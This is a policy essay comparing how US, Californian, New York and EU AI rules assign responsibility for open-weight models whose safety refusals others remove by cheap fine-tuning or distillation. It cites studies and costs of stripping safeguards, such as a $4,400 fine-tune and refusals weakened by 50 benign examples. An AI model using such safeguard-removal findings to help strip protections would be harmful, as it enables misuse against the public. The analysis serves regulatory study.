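Nuclear policymakers compare the time a conversion takes with the time others need to respond. *Breakout time* is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it turned its existing enrichment programme to that purpose. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran wanted to raise Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. If inspectors need a month to notice and governments need four months to agree on a response, the response would come too late for a three-month breakout but in time for a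 one-year breakout. Breakout time does not include the additional time needed to build a weapon from the uranium.

The same comparison applies to hosted AI models. Anthropic took about four and a half hours to switch off Fable 5, which is fast enough to interrupt a project that takes weeks but too slow to stop someone who needs a single answer. Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't respond, so slower conversion helps only by giving defenders more time to prepare.

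### A model that "could be easily modified"

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register (2023), was the AI rule closest to the gun test. It defined a *dual-use foundation model* as a broadly trained, widely applicable model with at least tens of billions of weights that performs very well at seriously dangerous tasks, or "could be easily modified" to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. This list limited which models the definition covered, roughly as the word "weapon" limits which objects gun law covers.

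Under the order, a model met the definition even if its developer released it with safeguards against these uses, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have had the same status. The think tank CNAS (2023) attributed the wording about modification to how easily people can train a model to stop refusing requests.

The order regulated the starting system and put the duties on the company developing it. The company had to tell the government about its training plans, its security, who held the weights and how the model did in safety tests, but it didn't need permission to release anything. Treating a guarded model as an unguarded one is easier to defend when it leads to a report rather than a ban, because requiring a report by mistake does much less harm than banning a model by mistake.

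The order never defined "easily", and in practice the reporting duties didn't depend on it. Until the Commerce Department wrote more detailed conditions, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The order's minimum size also excluded some models that are easy to convert, including the 8-billion-weight Llama in FAR.AI's tests. Once stripped, that model scored more than three quarters as high as the largest Llama.

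President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes his own order of June 2026, which created a category of "covered frontier models" for voluntary oversight but did not require licenses for them.

### Who answers for a derivative

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) specified much more fully who is responsible after a conversion. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The developer was also responsible for the model's *derivatives*, which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies that other people had fine-tuned. But if someone fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million on it, the result became a new covered model and that person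 became its developer.

The bill kept the original developer responsible after a cheap conversion and shifted responsibility to whoever did the conversion only if it was expensive. This is sound because if $200 of work makes a model dangerous, nearly all of the dangerous ability came from the original developer, who could have foreseen the change. If someone else spends $50 million, much of the ability may come from their work, and they can afford to test the model.

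Developers were responsible for taking reasonable care, not for paying for every harm a stripped copy caused. Before training, a developer had to write a safety plan that included tests of the model and its derivatives and explained how those tests dealt with later modifications. It couldn't release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The state could seek fines for a violation that led to such a harm, but otherwise it could only ask a court to order the developer to comply, according to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*. A developer of open weights would probably have had to do something like the malicious fine-tuning that OpenAI later did with gpt-oss.

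SB 1047 also contained a limited test of marginal risk. A harm didn't count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get without a covered model or derivative. The bill's shutdown requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled. This spared developers of open-weight models the impossible task of shutting down downloaded copies, but it also left those copies outside the requirement.

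The bill's final text appears to contain a drafting mistake. Read literally, it counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a $200 fine-tune would be neither a derivative nor a new covered model. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended that. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described the July version as covering copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, whatever the cost. A California State Assembly analysis also gives the threshold for a new covered model without a dollar figure. Someone seems to have later added the $10 million condition to both definitions when it belonged in only one. Even under the literal reading, the developer's tests had to address later modifications, which the bill defined to include "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse".

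thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* records that an earlier draft set the threshold at 25% of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, 25% is 5 × 10²⁵, not far above the fixed threshold. For a model trained with ten times as much compute, 25% is 5 × 10²⁶, while the fixed threshold is only 1.5% of the original training compute. As models grow, a fixed threshold therefore transfers responsibility from the first developer after a smaller relative change, while a percentage threshold still requires a large one.

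Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and said that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

### One third of the original training

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer then has extra safety duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, anyone who modifies someone else's model using more than a third of the compute used to train the original becomes the modified model's "provider", the Act's term for the company legally responsible for it.

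Developers often keep the original model's training compute secret. If the modifier can't find it out, the European Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Someone who exceeds the threshold when modifying a model without systemic risk has to document only the modification, including any new training data. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first. It described the threshold as indicative, so it can change it without amending the AI Act.

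OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b in 2.1 million processor-hours. A third of that is 700,000 hours, which would cost about $1.4 million at $2 an hour. The attacker OpenAI imagined for its tests had a budget of millions and could have crossed that threshold. But someone who only removed the model's refusals would have used a tiny fraction of that amount and would not have become its provider. *The Open-Weight Paradox* calls this a blind spot, because the modifications that matter most for safety use too little computing to count under the guidelines.

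Two other EU rules depend on what a modification does rather than how much compute it takes. Under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, a company can become the provider by substantially modifying a system or by putting a general model to a high-risk use. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who posts a stripped model for free may escape liability under it, while a company that sells access to the same model could still be liable.

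### Similarly safe or safer

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, includes roughly the reverse of the argument from cheap conversion. A developer can do less work on a new model, such as by not hiring outside evaluators, if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full risk assessment. The new model must not score more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks or create materially different ways for harm to happen. The developer must also know the earlier model well and know of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would raise the risk.

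This comparison is better than one based on the cost of conversion because it is based on what the two systems do. It also limits the problem of long chains, since the model used for comparison generally needs its own full assessment.

The comparison works only if the developer tests the right things. Suppose a company fine-tunes its own assessed model on harmless customer-service records and accidentally weakens its refusals, as happened in FAR.AI's experiment with 50 safe examples. The new model would score about the same on science and hacking benchmarks, so it would look equally safe on those tests. The company would find the problem only by testing the refusals again.

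The Code regulates models with systemic risk and holds their developers responsible. It requires safeguards to be robust enough for the way a developer releases its model, and it gives fine-tuning attacks as an example of what they should withstand. A developer that releases open weights can't easily meet that standard with refusals alone. The developer would have to show that a copy with the refusals removed is acceptably safe, or find safeguards that survive fine-tuning better than current ones do.

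### Distillation in New York

Distillation doesn't fit rules about copies, because it doesn't copy or change the original system's weights. The new model learns from the original's answers and may have started as an entirely different model. Under SB 1047, a distilled model would not have been a derivative, because the bill counted only copies of the original as derivatives. The developer's safety plan would have had to consider whether people could use its model to create another covered model, but a distilled model cheap enough to fall below the thresholds would not have been covered.

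New York legislators tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025. It counted a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million, or if someone spent more than $5 million on compute to distill it from such a model. Whoever did the distilling was responsible for the result. But the main duties applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a newcomer that spent $6 million on distillation would not have had those duties.

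The $5 million minimum also excluded distillation that costs far less. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open-weight model on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors, or about $14 at $2 per processor-hour, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition maths. Such a small run can't pass on all of the larger model's knowledge, and this one mostly taught a capable model to reason for longer. But lawmakers should worry about this kind of conversion too, because it gets a lot from an existing model for very little money.

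California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and other material changes, but the law has no separate test for distillation. Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, close to SB 53. If its amended definition works the same way, a distilled model counts only if it passes 10²⁶ operations itself. The EU's AI Act comes closer to counting distillation because it includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

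### One fine-tune under every rule

Suppose a large American company releases an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. If a processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the training cost about $280 million. A hobbyist then fine-tunes away the model's refusals and posts the result online. The fine-tuning takes 2,200 processor-hours and costs $4,400, the amount Anthropic's researchers needed for GLM-5.3. It uses about 3 × 10²¹ operations, less than 0.002% of the original training.

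| Rule | The company that released the model | The hobbyist who removed the refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gun test, by analogy | Has a seller's duties, if the model counts as a weapon | Few duties, unless making weapons as a business |
| Executive Order 14110 | Reports on the model, with or without safeguards | Probably none |
| SB 1047 | Tests for this kind of change and takes reasonable care before release | Does not become the developer |
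| EU guidelines | Remains the provider of the original | Does not become a provider |
| EU Code of Practice, if signed | Makes safeguards robust enough for open release | None |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Has duties for the original model | None, since this is not distillation |
| SB 53 | Publishes its safety framework and reports on the original model | Probably none |

The hobbyist's fine-tune would have to be about 9,500 times as large to reach SB 1047's threshold and 21,000 times as large to reach the EU's. If the company kept its training compute secret, the EU's substitute figure would apply, and the fine-tune would still have to be about 1,000 times as large.

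None of the AI rules clearly gives the hobbyist a duty. This gap matters less than it seems, because someone who wants to commit a crime won't file a safety report, and ordinary criminal law covers the crime. Gun law also puts most of its duties on the seller. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) reports ATF's position that people may make detectable guns for personal use and generally don't need to give them serial numbers unless they make guns as a business.

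It matters more whether the rule makes the company consider, before release, that a hobbyist could convert its model. SB 1047 would have explicitly required this, and the EU Code requires it of companies that sign. Executive Order 14110 required the company to report a model that people could easily convert, but not to test the converted version. The EU's one-third rule doesn't make the company consider conversion, because it only determines whether someone else becomes a provider.

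### What compute thresholds miss

Training compute is a reasonable rough measure of how much ability a developer has put into a model, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a later change is, because some changes, such as removing refusals, only give users access to abilities the model already has.

Large modifications can also be harmless. A company that spent $100 million training the same model to write better in Indian languages would cross both the Californian and European thresholds without making the model any better at designing weapons. A compute threshold for modifications would therefore apply to this company but not to the hobbyist.

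Compute thresholds are still useful because developers know how much compute they plan to use before training starts, and a high threshold spares students and small businesses from paperwork. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recommends that compute set only the minimum level of control, because more efficient training methods keep weakening the link between compute and ability. Tests of dangerous abilities would then count for more. Under this proposal, a model whose safeguards people can remove would get the strictest conditions at its level or move up a level until its developer supplied better evidence.

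*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes putting controls in the hardware instead, with chips that log training runs and limit unverified ones. Such chips might record a fine-tune that takes 2,200 hours in a data centre, but they would be much less useful against a ten-minute edit on an ordinary computer, especially one that people already own.

A regulator could make a rule both clear and relevant by choosing a reference conversion, much as the Supreme Court used the starter gun. The reference might be whatever a skilled team can do to the model in a week for $10,000. Before release, the developer would have to carry out that conversion and test the result for a short list of dangerous abilities. Announcing the budget in advance should reduce the vagueness O'Connor objected to, and the rule would depend on what the converted model can do. The regulator would have to update the budget as conversion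 gets cheaper, and attackers with more money could still produce more dangerous models. But a $10,000 budget would cover the hobbyist's fine-tune, which every compute threshold discussed here misses.

### The bills before Congress

In December 2026 Congress had three major proposals to regulate the most advanced models, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. These powers could apply to a convertible model before its release, but they don't by themselves determine who is responsible for a copy that someone else has modified.

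Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the bill itself would not set one for how well safeguards must survive conversion. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Its effect on conversion would depend on what the regulator examined. If the regulator tested an open-weight model only with its safeguards in place, it could approve a model whose safeguards people would remove within days. If every modified copy counted as a new release, people would need approval for thousands of harmless fine-tunes.

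The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could test models without their safeguards before release. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability rule covers misalignment better than misuse. If a criminal removes a model's safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital, the model has done what its user intended, and the developer could argue that the rule doesn't apply. That argument would be weaker if a customer fine-tuned the model on ordinary business records and it then harmed someone without being told to. A court would still have to decide whether the customer's version counted as the developer's model, a question that SB 1047's rule for derivatives would have settled.
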